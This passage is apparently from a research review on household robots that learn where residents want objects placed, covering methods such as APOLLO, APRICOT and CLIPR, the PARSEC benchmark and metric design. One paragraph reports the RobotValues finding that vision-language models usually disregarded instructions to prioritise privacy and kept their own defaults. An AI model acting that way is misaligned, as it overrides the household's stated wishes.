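Most methods for choosing a shelf must assign one to every object. APOLLO, Collin and Ayub's method, adds "unplaced" to the list of surfaces, so the robot can learn to leave an object unplaced just as it learns to put bread on the bottom left.

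APOLLO starts with a small neural network for one resident and one environment. To train it, a program takes one of the resident's past arrangements, marks up to six objects as unplaced, and has the network predict where they were. The program creates up to eight of these training examples from each arrangement, so five arrangements give at most 40.

The network learns a list of 32 numbers for each object, E(x), and for each surface, E(s). It scores an object on a surface as

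score(x, s) = E(x) · (E(s) + c + α g) + b

Here c is the average of the lists for the objects already on that surface, so the score rises if the new object resembles them. The list g is the average of c over all surfaces in the room, with a learned list in place of c for any empty surface. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the rest of the room counts for this surface, and b is a learned adjustment that applies to every object.

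Suppose each list has only two numbers and a packet of oatmeal is at (1, 1). For the top shelf, E(s) is (0.4, 0.1), c is (0.8, 0.2), g is (0.3, 0.1), α is 0.5 and b is 0.3. The sum in brackets is (1.35, 0.35), so the score is 1.35 + 0.35 + 0.3 = 2.00. If the bottom shelf scores 1.88 and "unplaced" scores 0.74, taking the exponential of each score and dividing each result by their sum gives probabilities of 0.46, 0.41 and 0.13.

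The robot then subtracts the second-highest probability from the highest. If the difference is below a threshold, it leaves the decision about the object to a language model, which uses the same prompts as Ramachandruni and Chernova's ContextSortLM. With a threshold of 0.15, the robot would use the language model for the oatmeal, whose probabilities of 0.46 and 0.41 differ by only 0.05, but not for an object with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.15.

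This rule detects doubt only when the two highest probabilities are close. If one surface has a probability of 0.30 and seven others have 0.10 each, the top two differ by 0.20, so the robot places the object despite a 70 per cent chance of being wrong. The rule also ignores how much trouble a mistake would cause. Under the assumptions above, asking would be worthwhile even for an object with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.15. But APOLLO never asks the resident, and instead the language model guesses again from the same arrangements.

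On the PARSEC benchmark, where every object belongs somewhere, APOLLO handed over 23 per cent of objects. It was only 2 percentage points more accurate than the network or ContextSortLM alone. Collin and Ayub picked the threshold by trying different values on predictions they already had, which may account for some of the gain.

The paper gives inconsistent run times for PARSEC. The text reports 0.102 seconds per scene for the network and 8.401 for ContextSortLM, but a table lists 0.00017 and 4.850. With either pair, APOLLO would be about four times as fast as ContextSortLM if the language model's time falls in proportion to the number of objects it handles. But the robot needed the language model for at least one object in 62 per cent of scenes, so if a request about one object takes nearly as long as a request about ten, APOLLO would be only about 1.6 times as fast.

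### Abstention in invented households

To test abstention, Collin and Ayub created APOR, a synthetic test set. A language model played 30 residents with ten styles of organising, and arranged objects in 150 rooms, six times each. In the "Cluttercore" style, the resident displays as much as possible, while the "Exclusionist" is very selective. The model could leave objects unplaced, and did so often enough that the researchers kept only a random 40 per cent of those objects. The preferences and the number of objects to leave out therefore don't come from real people.

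The table gives the share of correct decisions. The last row is calculated from the share of objects that should be left unplaced in each style.

| | All objects | Objects that belong on a surface | Objects that belong unplaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| APOLLO's network alone | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| APOLLO | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Never placing anything | about 0.30 | 0 | 1 |

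APOLLO beat ContextSortLM overall because it correctly left more objects unplaced. When an object did belong on a surface, ContextSortLM chose the right surface more often. A robot that never placed anything would also beat ContextSortLM overall, so APOLLO's lead is less impressive than it first appears. On the "Exclusionist" style, such a robot would score about 0.72, close to APOLLO's 0.77. APOLLO's ability to place objects is clearer on "Cluttercore", where it scored 0.28 and a robot that did nothing would score about 0.03.

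For APOR, the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.05, yet APOLLO still handed over 57 per cent of objects to the language model, so the network was close to a tie on more than half its decisions. The language model improved placement from 0.17 to 0.25 but reduced correct abstention from 0.56 to 0.47. In the third of rooms with the most complex furniture, correct abstention fell to 0.38.

Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how bad each mistake is. APOR counts an object on the wrong shelf and an object wrongly left out as equal mistakes, whereas in the earlier example the wrong shelf is five times as bad. A robot that correctly labels a light bulb "unplaced" and keeps it out of the pantry still has to decide what to do with the bulb it is holding.

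Collin and Ayub also put some objects on the wrong surfaces before the robot started. APOLLO's overall score fell from 0.327 to 0.324 with one of five objects misplaced, and from 0.359 to 0.354 with two of ten misplaced. As with ContextSortLM, a few misplaced objects had little effect on where APOLLO put the rest. They did not score whether the robot detected or corrected the misplaced objects.

### Choosing which question to ask

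If a resident's past arrangements support two shelves equally well, asking the resident might help more than guessing again. *APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for choosing what to ask when a robot is putting groceries in a fridge. The robot first sees two demonstrations by the resident. A language model then writes five descriptions of what the resident might want, each consistent with both demonstrations, and the robot treats them as equally likely.

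Before asking, the robot makes a plan for each description and checks whether one plan would be good enough under all five. Suppose a plan puts all four new items in the right place under four of the descriptions, and three of the four under the fifth. Its expected shortfall is 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.05. That is below the method's limit of 0.07, so the robot carries out the plan without asking. If the plan misplaced one item under each of two descriptions, the shortfall would be 0.10 and the robot would ask. The robot therefore doesn't ask the resident about vegetables when there are none in the bag.

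The language model writes two yes-or-no questions for each pair of the five descriptions, 20 in all. The robot picks the question with the highest information gain, or expected drop in uncertainty. If the five descriptions are equally likely, the robot starts with log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, of uncertainty. A question that separates two descriptions from the other three removes 0.97 bits on average, while one that separates one description from the other four removes 0.72. The robot would ask the first question, then check again whether one of its plans is good enough.

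Wang and colleagues tested this on 100 computer-generated cases, with a language model answering as the resident. The question counts for the two middle methods are calculated from the percentage reductions the researchers report.

| Method | Preferences inferred correctly | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 35% | 0 |
| A language model runs the whole conversation | 39% | about 7.7 |
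| A language model chooses questions and picks from candidate descriptions | 43% | about 4.0 |
| APRICOT | 58% | 2.15 |

Accuracy rose by 23 percentage points with about two questions, while the methods that used more questions gained less. In one example, the language model that ran the whole conversation used up its questions going through the possible places for one category. The other method misinterpreted a "no" and picked the wrong description.

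APRICOT still got 42 per cent of preferences wrong. The method assumes that one of its five descriptions is equivalent to what the resident wants. If none is, the robot can only choose a wrong description, however well the resident answers its questions.

People also make mistakes when a question is hard to answer. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, argue that choosing questions by information gain alone doesn't account for this, and that wrong or uncertain answers lead to more questions. A yes-or-no question that splits the possibilities in half gives 1 bit of information if the answer is reliable, but only 0.28 bits if the resident answers wrongly one time in five. An easier question that splits them 20 to 80 gives 0.72 bits if the resident always answers correctly. A robot may therefore learn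 more by asking "Does this yoghurt go next to the milk?" than "Do you keep dairy products together?"

### Asking while the object is in someone's hand

A robot also has to decide when to ask. In *EgoAsk*, the smart-glasses system of Hu and colleagues, the robot sees what the resident sees and asks about an object while the resident is handling it. The system searches a catalogue for household tasks that involve that kind of object and that the robot can do. A language model then looks for personal facts that would change how the robot does these tasks. For each fact, the model has to invent two answers and explain how each would affect the robot's choice. This should exclude questions whose answers make no difference.

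The system drops questions about facts the robot already knows, then scores each remaining question from 0 to 2 for its relevance to what the resident is doing and gives it another score for how useful it will be later. It multiplies the two, so a zero on either rules the question out for now. When someone is drinking from a cup, "What do you usually drink from this cup?" scores well on both.

In the study, the robot could ask at most three questions about each of five objects. Questions during the tidying helped the 18 participants keep track of what information the robot still lacked. Participants also had less need to think back to what they had been doing, rating this need at 3.56 out of 7, compared with 5.33 when the questions came afterwards. Eleven preferred questions during the task, five preferred them afterwards, and two preferred to decide for themselves what to teach.

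These gains are in how the teaching felt to participants. Hu and colleagues did not measure whether the robot learned more or learned correctly. Some participants also found the questions disruptive, and one was already handling later objects while the robot was still asking about the first. Another suggested that the robot ask immediately only about things whose place varies. This fits the expected-cost reasoning, because the robot can work out fixed places by looking.

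### When habits change

A robot with a good memory can become worse at its job when residents change their minds. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 40 simulated residents who asked an assistant to fetch things or put them away. The assistant keeps written notes about each resident. If it has no relevant note and the request is ambiguous, it may ask one question. If it then does the wrong thing, the resident corrects it.

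After the assistant's first round of learning, the researchers reversed the residents' preferences. For example, someone who had wanted things on high shelves for hygiene now wanted them on low shelves for easy access. The assistant could then learn again, and the researchers tested it after each round without allowing questions or corrections.

| What the assistant could learn from | Success after first learning | Success after preferences changed |
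|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% |
| Questions before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% |
| Corrections after acting | 67.9% | 68.3% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% |

Questions alone raised success by about 22 percentage points at first. After the change, the assistant that used only questions did worse than one without memory, because it already had an answer in its notes and so did not ask. Corrections solved this problem. Adding questions to corrections made little difference to the final scores, but it prevented many early mistakes.

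Liang and colleagues also derive a limit on the number of mistakes. Suppose there are T tasks, preferences change K times, and a share γ of the tasks is ambiguous. If the assistant can ask k questions about each ambiguous task, each with m possible answers, the expected number of mistakes is at most about

K + γT / mᵏ

With 1,000 tasks, three changes, 200 ambiguous tasks and one yes-or-no question per ambiguous task, the limit is 3 + 200/2, or 103. With two questions per ambiguous task, it is 3 + 200/4, or 53. The formula assumes that the resident answers truthfully and corrects the first mistake after every change, and that each question reduces the chance of error as much as possible.

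The last assumption is the least likely to hold for tidying. A resident notices at once when a robot brings the wrong drink, but may take a week to find scissors it put in the wrong drawer, and may then move them without telling the robot. The robot then has to infer the correction from the scissors' new location.

Suppose the scissors have been in the drawer for months, and the robot estimates a 2 per cent chance that the resident has recently chosen a new place for them. It then finds them on a hook. If the hook is the new place, they would be there on 90 per cent of visits, and if it isn't, on 2 per cent. One sighting raises the probability of a change from 2 to 48 per cent, so this is a good moment to ask. If the resident uses the scissors and hangs them up again, the probability rises to 98 per cent and the robot can stop putting them in the drawer. A robot that only counted sightings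 would, after 20 in the drawer, need 21 on the hook before it switched.

### How to remember a correction

In Liang and colleagues' system, a language model first checks whether a remark contains personal information, so nothing is stored for "thank you". It then summarises the remark and looks for a similar note. If it finds one, it replaces that note with a merged version; otherwise, it adds a new note.

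Merging keeps the memory short but can obscure what the resident meant. In one of the paper's examples, a resident called Kate likes Coke but prefers tea when sleepy. The correction about tea should add an exception and leave the general rule in place. In another, the assistant's information about a resident listed herbal tea as a favourite and iced tea for when the resident was thirsty. After the resident switched from herbal tea to coffee, the assistant's summary mentioned only coffee. The summary may have omitted iced tea because it was irrelevant to that request, but a merge could also delete a preference the resident never withdrew.

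When someone corrects an object's place, a tidying robot should record the object, its new place, who made the correction, when, and under what conditions. It should also keep the old place, marked as out of date, in case the change was temporary. For example, a resident who moves the toaster into a cupboard before a party may not want it kept there.

Hu and colleagues' system stores the source and date of each fact and keeps qualifiers such as "only", but one participant complained that the robot said it had remembered the answer without saying what it had remembered. The researchers recommend that a robot repeat its interpretation of an answer, ask whether the answer applies once or always if that is unclear, and let residents undo the interpretation and inspect and delete what the robot has stored.

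### What a shared room can't show

These methods either give each resident a separate memory or treat the household as one person. But a shared toaster can be in only one place at a time. Suppose the robot finds it on the counter on ten visits and in the cupboard on ten others. The same counts could come from one resident taking it out each morning and putting it away after breakfast, or from Alice wanting it on the counter while Ben keeps putting it in the cupboard.

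A robot that records who moves things could tell these cases apart, because Alice would always take the toaster out and Ben would always put it away. But if Alice gives up, the robot will find the toaster in the cupboard on every visit, as if everyone agreed. The robot can learn from a stable arrangement which rule the household follows, but not whether the others accepted it, lost the argument or never noticed.

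Researchers have rarely tested robots on such disagreements in tidying. *Household navigation and manipulation for everyday object rearrangement tasks* (2023) used two people's different preferences for eight objects, but the robot followed each person's preferences in separate runs. *COMMET* (2025) deals with interruptions, such as a second person using the space the robot needs or giving it a competing command. A language model infers from five earlier cases how the robot's user likes to resolve such conflicts, then predicts that user's choice without considering the second person's preferences.

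*Robots as Mediators to Resolve Multi-User Preference Conflicts* (Civit, Stower and colleagues, 2024) lists, but does not test, nine things a robot could do when residents disagree. It could wait for them to agree, choose at random, follow an expert, find a compromise, follow the strongest preference, alternate between preferences, use an optimisation algorithm, or discuss the matter with one person or with everyone. Some of these suit music or room temperature better than storage. If the toaster's place alternates each week, both residents will look for it in the wrong place half the time.

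The robot could also weigh the residents' reasons, as Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025) propose in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*. Each option and each reason starts with a strength between 0 and 1. For an option with starting strength τ, the robot adds up the strengths of the reasons for it and subtracts those of the reasons against it to get E. The final strength is

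τ + (1 − τ) × E² / (1 + E²) if E is positive

τ − τ × E² / (1 + E²) otherwise

Suppose Alice wants the peanut butter on the counter for convenience, and Ben wants it in the cupboard because of an allergy. Alice's reason has strength 0.6 and Ben's has strength 0.9. Each reason counts for one place and against the other, and both places start at 0.5. For the cupboard, E is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, which gives a final strength of 0.54. The counter ends at 0.46, so the jar goes in the cupboard.

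This approach lets the robot show residents which reason decided the outcome, and it lets them object to a place without naming a better one. But the result depends on who sets the numbers. If Alice can rate convenience at 1, the method picks the counter, so residents who exaggerate will get their way. The researchers demonstrated the method on a disagreement about an assessment between a care recipient and a caregiver, whose roles are clearer than those of two flatmates.

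The residents could settle the rule and tell the robot, but it might not comply. In *RobotValues*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) gave ten vision-language models more than 8,000 computer-generated household scenes in which each possible action favoured a different value. By default, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy. When the researchers told the models to prioritise a value that conflicted with these tendencies, the models chose the wrong action 80 per cent of the time on average. A robot might therefore tidy a teenager's drawers even after the household has told it to stay out of them.

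Asking one person may not settle a disagreement either. If Ben says the toaster belongs in the cupboard, the robot has learned only what Ben wants. If Ben works from home and Alice doesn't, he will answer most of the questions, and the robot will gradually arrange the kitchen the way he likes it. The right person to ask also depends on the object. Alice can decide where her jar of peanut butter goes, but she can't decide for Ben that it is safe beside his bread. For a shared toaster, the robot would need answers from both of them.

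If the answers conflict, the robot can tell both residents and leave the toaster alone until they agree. But leaving it alone favours whoever moved the toaster last, just as a penalty on change favours the existing arrangement.

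## Measuring accuracy on new objects and in new homes

To test a robot's guesses, researchers hide part of a resident's arrangement, let the robot complete it, and compare the result with where the resident had put things. The score depends on how they count the differences.

Suppose a resident keeps a mug, a cup and a glass on shelf 1, and rice and pasta on shelf 2. Starting with empty shelves, the robot puts the food on shelf 1 and the mug, cup and glass on shelf 2. Its placement accuracy is 0, even though it grouped the objects correctly.

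Ramachandruni and Chernova therefore use two further measures in PARSEC. The scene edit distance is the smallest number of objects someone would have to move to turn the robot's arrangement into the resident's. The number of incorrectly grouped objects is the smallest number someone would have to move to group the objects as the resident does, regardless of which surface each group is on.

| What the robot did | Placement accuracy | Scene edit distance | Incorrectly grouped objects |
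|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped the two shelves | 0% | 5 | 0 |
| Put only the glass on the wrong shelf | 80% | 1 | 1 |
| Found the mug and the rice in place, and put the other three on the wrong shelves | 0% | 3 | 2 |

In the last row, the quickest way to restore the groups is to swap the mug and the rice, the two objects the resident had already placed. This swap is valid under the grouping count, but the resident might not want those objects moved.

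Placement accuracy suits comparisons between methods because it doesn't depend on how many objects a scene has. The edit distance measures how much work the robot leaves for the resident. The grouping count helps explain why a robot fails, but it is a fair score by itself only if the surfaces are interchangeable, like the shelves of a bookcase. A robot that swapped the contents of the fridge and the freezer would group every object correctly but put them all in the wrong place.

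Collin and Ayub score each scene and then average the scores, so a scene with one missing object counts as much as a scene with nine. If the robot correctly places the one object in the first scene and three of the nine in the second, it scores 67 per cent, although it has placed only 40 per cent of the objects correctly.

A resident may care whether the whole shelf is right, which is much rarer than a single object being right. If a robot places each object correctly 59 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four objects all right 12 per cent of the time and ten objects all right 0.5 per cent. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true figures would be somewhat higher.

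Some tests have no resident's arrangement to compare with, so Kreis and colleagues compare a new item with up to three of its nearest neighbours on the shelf, giving closer ones more weight. The simpler version of their score averages four parts: similarity of content, same packaging, both edible or both not, and same orientation. Suppose a robot puts washing-up liquid beside a bottle of cooking oil and their contents have a similarity of 0.2. The score is (0.2 + 1 + 0 + 1)/4, or 0.55, not far below the 0.60 to 0.63 that their own method averaged. Because the score depends only on neighbours, swapping the contents of whole shelves would not change it. The method's language model also ranks places using the same four attributes, so the score measures how well the robot applied them, not whether a resident would have used them.

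### When several places would do

Placement accuracy has a ceiling below 100 per cent when residents vary where they put an object. Suppose a resident is happy with the peanut butter on either of two shelves and keeps it on the bottom left 60 per cent of the time and on the top right 40 per cent. A robot that always chooses the bottom left scores 60 per cent, and one that picks at random in the resident's proportions scores 0.6² + 0.4², or 52 per cent, even though both always put the jar somewhere the resident is happy with.

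The size of this effect in PARSEC is unknown, because the published scores don't include an estimate of how accurately residents would predict their own placements. Each participant arranged several sets of objects, so researchers could estimate that accuracy from the objects that appear in more than one set.

*RoboTidy* offers a more direct remedy by ranking the containers its creators consider acceptable for each object. To do the same for one person's preferences, researchers would have to ask that person about every object on every surface. For 15 objects and six surfaces, that means 90 judgements instead of 15 placements.

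Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, did the opposite with the Housekeep data, which lists several approved places for many objects. They gave a language model eight places to choose from, of which two to five were acceptable, and counted only one as correct. A model that always avoided the unacceptable places and chose at random among the rest would score between 20 and 50 per cent. Without information about the resident, the models they tested averaged 28 per cent, a low score that is still compatible with a good sense of where things can go.

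### What PARSEC contains

Ramachandruni and Chernova hired 75 people through the online research platform Prolific and removed three who failed attention checks. Each of the remaining 72 arranged six sets of objects in one environment, such as a particular fridge. The sets mixed objects that suited the environment with random household items, and the researchers told participants to place only what seemed relevant. This produced 432 arrangements with 93 kinds of object.

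The 15 environments cover five tasks: stocking a pantry, filling a fridge, and arranging a bathroom cabinet, a bedroom dresser or a display shelf. They fall into three categories by layout: identical surfaces stacked in a column, identical surfaces in a grid, and a mix of different surfaces, such as shelves and a table.

To create a test from one person's six arrangements, the researchers treat one as the answer and the others as past arrangements. They remove some or all of the objects from the answer, and the robot has to put them back. They expand the 432 arrangements into 110,000 examples by varying which objects are missing and which past arrangements the robot sees. The evaluation uses about 3,500.

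The 110,000 examples come from only 72 people, so they are not independent. If a method's accuracy varies between residents with a standard deviation of 0.2, its average over 72 residents has a standard error of about 0.024. With 110,000 independent examples, the standard error would be less than 0.002. Comparing two methods on the same residents reduces the uncertainty, but the 0.02 lead that Collin and Ayub report for APOLLO is still small for a sample of this size.

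The researchers split the data in two ways. In the first, they train a method on about four-fifths of the residents and test it on the others, in environments that also appear in the training data. In the second, they leave a whole category of layout out of training and test the method on it. For example, they might train a method on columns and grids and then test it on mixed furniture.

### How real people differ from rules

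Ramachandruni and Chernova found that real people's fridge arrangements varied more than those of invented residents who follow fixed rules, such as putting soda cans and eggs on the top door shelf or produce on the middle shelf. They compared two invented residents with five real people who had arranged the same fridge, and used WordNet to measure how similar the arrangements were.

This comparison covers one fridge, but the scores suggest that the difference matters in general. ConSOR completed at least 91 per cent of scenes perfectly in its creators' rule-based tests, but placed only 37 per cent of objects correctly for new residents in PARSEC. TidyBot's method placed 91 per cent of new objects correctly in its original test and 44 per cent in PARSEC. That fall overstates the effect of using real people, because the PARSEC version learned from one past arrangement chosen at random, while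 the original received examples that followed a clear rule.

PARSEC's participants arranged objects online, in furniture that the researchers supplied, rather than in their own homes, and they did not need to find anything there afterwards.

### How accurately the methods placed objects

The table gives placement accuracy. The three layout columns and the first average are for new residents in familiar environments, and the last column is for layouts left out of training.

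| Method | Column | Grid | Mixed | Average | Average, new layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| APRICOT without its questions | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| TidyBot, one random past arrangement | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| ConSOR | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Abdo and colleagues' collaborative filtering | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
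| NeatNet | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.28 | – |
| Brawner and Littman's method | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 | – |

ContextSortLM and APRICOT, which use both past arrangements and the current one, scored higher than the methods that use only one of these. Brawner and Littman's method also uses both but came last. Ramachandruni and Chernova attribute its low score to the shortage of training data and to its lack of general knowledge about what objects and places are for. A robot choosing at random among four surfaces would score 0.25.

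The three highest-scoring methods rely on a language model that the researchers did not train on PARSEC, so every environment is equally new to them. Their scores are therefore exactly the same in new layouts as in familiar ones, which isn't evidence that they adapt well. Only the results for ConSOR and collaborative filtering show the effect of changing the layout. ConSOR's score fell most in mixed furniture, from 0.35 to 0.27, while collaborative filtering's hardly changed. The researchers suggest that methods based on past arrangements may carry over to new layouts better than those based on the current arrangement, but say that this needs more experiments.

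ContextSortLM did best in mixed furniture, even though such furniture seems more complicated. People tend to give each object a particular place when the surfaces differ, such as the table for self-care items. With identical shelves, they care more about which objects go together and may use the left and right shelves interchangeably. Placement accuracy then counts many harmless choices as mistakes, so the score of 0.54 for columns may understate how well the method captured those residents' preferences.

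### How full the furniture is

Ramachandruni and Chernova also compared the methods when the furniture already held 0, 4, 8 or 12 objects. ContextSortLM had the lowest average edit distance at every level, followed by APRICOT, but ContextSortLM's results varied widely in the fuller scenes.

Errors like the swapped shelves mostly disappeared once about eight objects were in place. By then, ConSOR, which uses only the current arrangement, did about as well as the TidyBot variant, which uses only a past one. So a robot seems to learn about as much from a well-filled shelf as from one example of how the resident filled it before.

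Edit distance doesn't reliably show whether a robot places objects more accurately as the furniture fills up, because it also falls when fewer objects are left to place. Suppose a finished pantry holds 14 objects and the robot misplaces half of the ones it has to add. The edit distance is 7 if the pantry started empty and 1 if it already held 12 objects, even though the error rate is the same. Comparing methods on equally full furniture avoids this problem.

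### What 108 raters thought

To check the automatic scores against human judgement, Ramachandruni and Chernova hired 108 people to assess 36 test scenes, three per scene. Each rater first studied the resident's past arrangements and summarised them in writing. The rater then saw the current arrangement, the objects to be placed and the results of four methods. They marked any result that perfectly matched the resident's preferences and ranked all four. The table shows how often raters called each method's result a perfect match.

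| Method | Column | Grid | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | 40.5% | 37.8% | 60.7% |
| APRICOT without its questions | 45.2% | 43.2% | 7.1% |
| TidyBot, one random past arrangement | 21.4% | 27.0% | 25.0% |
| ConSOR | 26.2% | 24.3% | 28.6% |
| None of them | 16.7% | 27.0% | 3.6% |

ContextSortLM and APRICOT were better in columns and grids according to both the raters and the automatic scores, but the raters slightly preferred APRICOT over ContextSortLM even though its placement accuracy was lower. The percentages correspond to 42 raters for columns and 37 for grids, so APRICOT led by only two people in each.

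Placement accuracy and raters' judgments disagreed much more on mixed furniture. APRICOT had the second-best accuracy, at 0.56, but only two of 28 raters accepted its result as a perfect match. Eight accepted ConSOR's, despite its lower accuracy of 0.35. A robot that crowds similar objects together, as APRICOT tends to, can get more than half its placements right and still produce a shelf that looks wrong. But the 28 raters saw only about nine scenes, so one or two unusual ones could have had a large effect.

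About one rater in six chose "none", and in grids more than one in four did. Some had written in their summaries that the resident's preferences were unclear. In those scenes, the past arrangements may not have contained enough information for anyone to choose well, and a better robot would not have helped much.

The rankings showed few statistically significant differences. ContextSortLM ranked above the TidyBot variant in columns and above APRICOT in mixed furniture, and no method stood out in grids. Raters may have tolerated most variations, but there were so few raters that real differences could also have gone undetected.

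The researchers used only scenes in which all four methods gave different answers, which left out the easy scenes where every method agreed. The percentages therefore don't show how often a robot would satisfy people in general.

The raters also didn't know the residents. They could judge whether a placement followed from the past arrangements, which is arguably a fairer test of the robot than a comparison with one hidden answer, but they could not know, for example, that a resident keeps the bottom shelf free for a child. Kapelyukh and Johns had each person score arrangements made for them, which is closer to what a household robot needs, but their test had only eight participants.

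### Language models from 2023

ContextSortLM, APRICOT and the TidyBot variant all used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. No one seems to have published a rerun of PARSEC with models from 2026. Collin and Ayub reused the original GPT-4 answers to keep their results comparable, so even APOLLO's 0.61 comes partly from a 2023 model.

Rerunning the test with a current model would help explain the remaining errors. If the current model also scored about 0.6, the limit would probably be the residents' inconsistency or the small amount of evidence about each of them. If it scored 0.8, the older model's reasoning was the problem. Since the PARSEC data are public, researchers would have to check that the answers were not in the newer model's training data.

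The closest available evidence comes from Hyk and Saisubramanian, who averaged results over Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-nano. They used the adapted Housekeep data and AmbiK, a set of ambiguous requests to a kitchen robot. Their method, CLIPR, asks the resident questions and records the answers as rules. If its accuracy drops, it can ask again, and it keeps a revised rule only if it does no worse on earlier decisions.

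| What the models had to work with | Adapted Housekeep | AmbiK |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the resident | 28.0% | 50.3% |
| TidyBot's method, a summary of solved examples | 35.5% | 75.3% |
| The solved examples themselves | 38.1% | 82.8% |
| CLIPR | 47.8% | 83.3% |

The tidying task was still hard for newer models, partly because of how the resident was simulated. For each kind of object, Hyk and Saisubramanian made the resident's favourite place the one that people in the Housekeep study had approved most often. These separate preferences follow no common scheme, so ten examples are little help in predicting the rest. Real residents' preferences may be more predictable.

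In the middle rows, using the examples alone worked slightly better than using a summary on Housekeep and clearly better on AmbiK. This is surprising, because TidyBot's original language model did much better with a summary. The tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but newer models may no longer need the summary.

Hyk and Saisubramanian also had 30 people use CLIPR and two other methods on a set of choices. Some resembled the kitchen choices used for learning, and others introduced new objects, diets or social situations, or had nothing to do with kitchens. All three methods did better on the unfamiliar choices. CLIPR scored 84.0 per cent on the familiar choices and 87.3 per cent on the unfamiliar ones.

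This is probably because the unfamiliar choices required less knowledge about the resident. In a simulated version of the study, models with no information about the resident got 55 per cent of the familiar choices right and 79 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. A high score on new cases therefore means little unless researchers also report the score a model would get using common sense alone.

### Four ways a case can be new

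A robot may encounter a new object, new furniture, a new resident, or a familiar resident in another home. Success in one of these cases doesn't imply success in the others.

| What is new | Example | What PARSEC tests |
|---|---|---|
| The object | a resident buys hummus for the first time | included, but with no separate score |
| The furniture | a home has a layout absent from the training data | tested by leaving out a category of layout |
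| The resident | a robot trained on other people's arrangements meets this person | always tested |
| The home, with the same resident | a resident moves and takes the robot along | not tested |

A "new object" can be a kind of object absent from the training data, as it is for ConSOR, or one that the resident has never placed before. A language model's training data probably mentions every object in PARSEC, so the second case is harder for it. The published scores combine objects the resident has never placed with ones that appear in past arrangements. If two-thirds of the objects had appeared before, a robot that placed 70 per cent of them correctly and 40 per cent of the others would average 60 per cent. That would match ContextSortLM's score, even though the robot misplaced most of the objects that were new to the resident. Researchers could calculate separate scores for the two groups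 from the existing data.

ConSOR's fall from 0.37 to 0.31 is the clearest measurement of the effect of new furniture. The test residents were new in both splits, so the splits differ mainly in layout. However, leaving out a whole layout gave ConSOR about 17 per cent fewer training examples, which may explain some of the fall.

Even when PARSEC tests a method on a new layout, with furniture that wasn't in its training, it supplies the same resident's past arrangements of that furniture. If someone bought a new chest of drawers, the robot would have no past arrangements of it and would have to work from how that person arranged the old one.

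The strongest part of the benchmark is that it tests every method on residents who weren't in its training data. A good score therefore can't come from memorising how a particular person arranges their shelves.

### The same resident in another home

PARSEC can't show whether a resident's habits carry over to another home, because each participant arranged only one environment. A robot that learned "mugs on the top left shelf" and one that learned "mugs within reach of the kettle" could score equally well. The second rule would probably still be useful after a move, but the first would be useful only by chance.

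Kapelyukh and Johns transferred preferences between scenes, but only between two sets of abstract blocks. Fashae and colleagues had the same 63 people arrange both a kitchen and a living room, once from scratch and once by changing an existing arrangement. Researchers could use such data to predict how each person would arrange the living room from how they arranged the kitchen. This would test prediction across rooms with different objects, but not across homes, where a resident has to find new places for the same objects, such as mugs.

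The robot would also have to apply what it remembers to an unfamiliar situation. *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (2025) tested this skill in simulation, with requests such as decorating a bedroom the way a person likes it. GPT-4o succeeded in 85 per cent of tasks that depended on one memory of that person and 64 per cent of those that depended on two. When it only had to identify the relevant fact among up to 20 memories, it was right at least 95 per cent of the time, so its main difficulty was using the facts. Four students who received the same kind of retrieved memories completed all 20 tasks they were given.

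In a proper test, each participant would arrange two homes with different layouts, using many of the same objects and a few new ones. The robot would study past arrangements of the first home and then place objects in the second. Participants should arrange the second home several times, so that researchers can distinguish a failure to carry habits over from the participant's ordinary inconsistency. They should also mark every place they would accept for each object.

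The test would need two comparisons. In one, the robot would study a stranger's first home instead of the participant's. Any success would then come from common sense and from habits that most people share. In the other, it would study past arrangements from the second home itself, which shows what it could achieve with direct evidence. The share of the personal benefit that survives the move is

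(own first home − stranger's first home) / (second home itself − stranger's first home)

Suppose placement accuracy is 0.46 with the participant's own first home, 0.40 with a stranger's home and 0.59 with the participant's second home. Compared with the stranger's home, the first home raises accuracy by 0.06 and the second raises it by 0.19. The first home therefore provides 0.06/0.19, or about a third, of the second home's gain.

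A study would need about 136 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average gain of 0.06, assuming that the difference between the robot's score with a participant's own first home and its score with a stranger's has a standard deviation of 0.25 across participants. That is nearly twice as many participants as PARSEC had, and each would have to do at least twice as much work.

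Researchers should report the grouping count as well as placement accuracy, since people may keep the same things together but on different shelves. If the new pantry has three shelves instead of four, the groups can't each have their own shelf, and researchers need the participant's own arrangement of that pantry to know which groups the participant combines.

The easiest way to start would be with pictures of two kitchens. People who are actually moving house would provide better evidence, but their arrangements may take weeks to settle, and many will use the move to throw things out or change habits they never liked. A robot that recreated the old kitchen would then be wrong, so the researchers would also have to ask residents which of the old places they had wanted to keep.

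## Trials in whole rooms, with robots and in lived-in homes

A robot can choose the right drawer for the scissors and still fail to put them there, because it doesn't detect them, can't grip them or gets stuck on the way. If choosing, travelling and handling each succeed 90 per cent of the time, the robot puts away about 73 per cent of objects. Researchers who test the whole job often tell the robot where things belong, so their results mostly measure the other steps.

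### Sorting, handling and crossing a house

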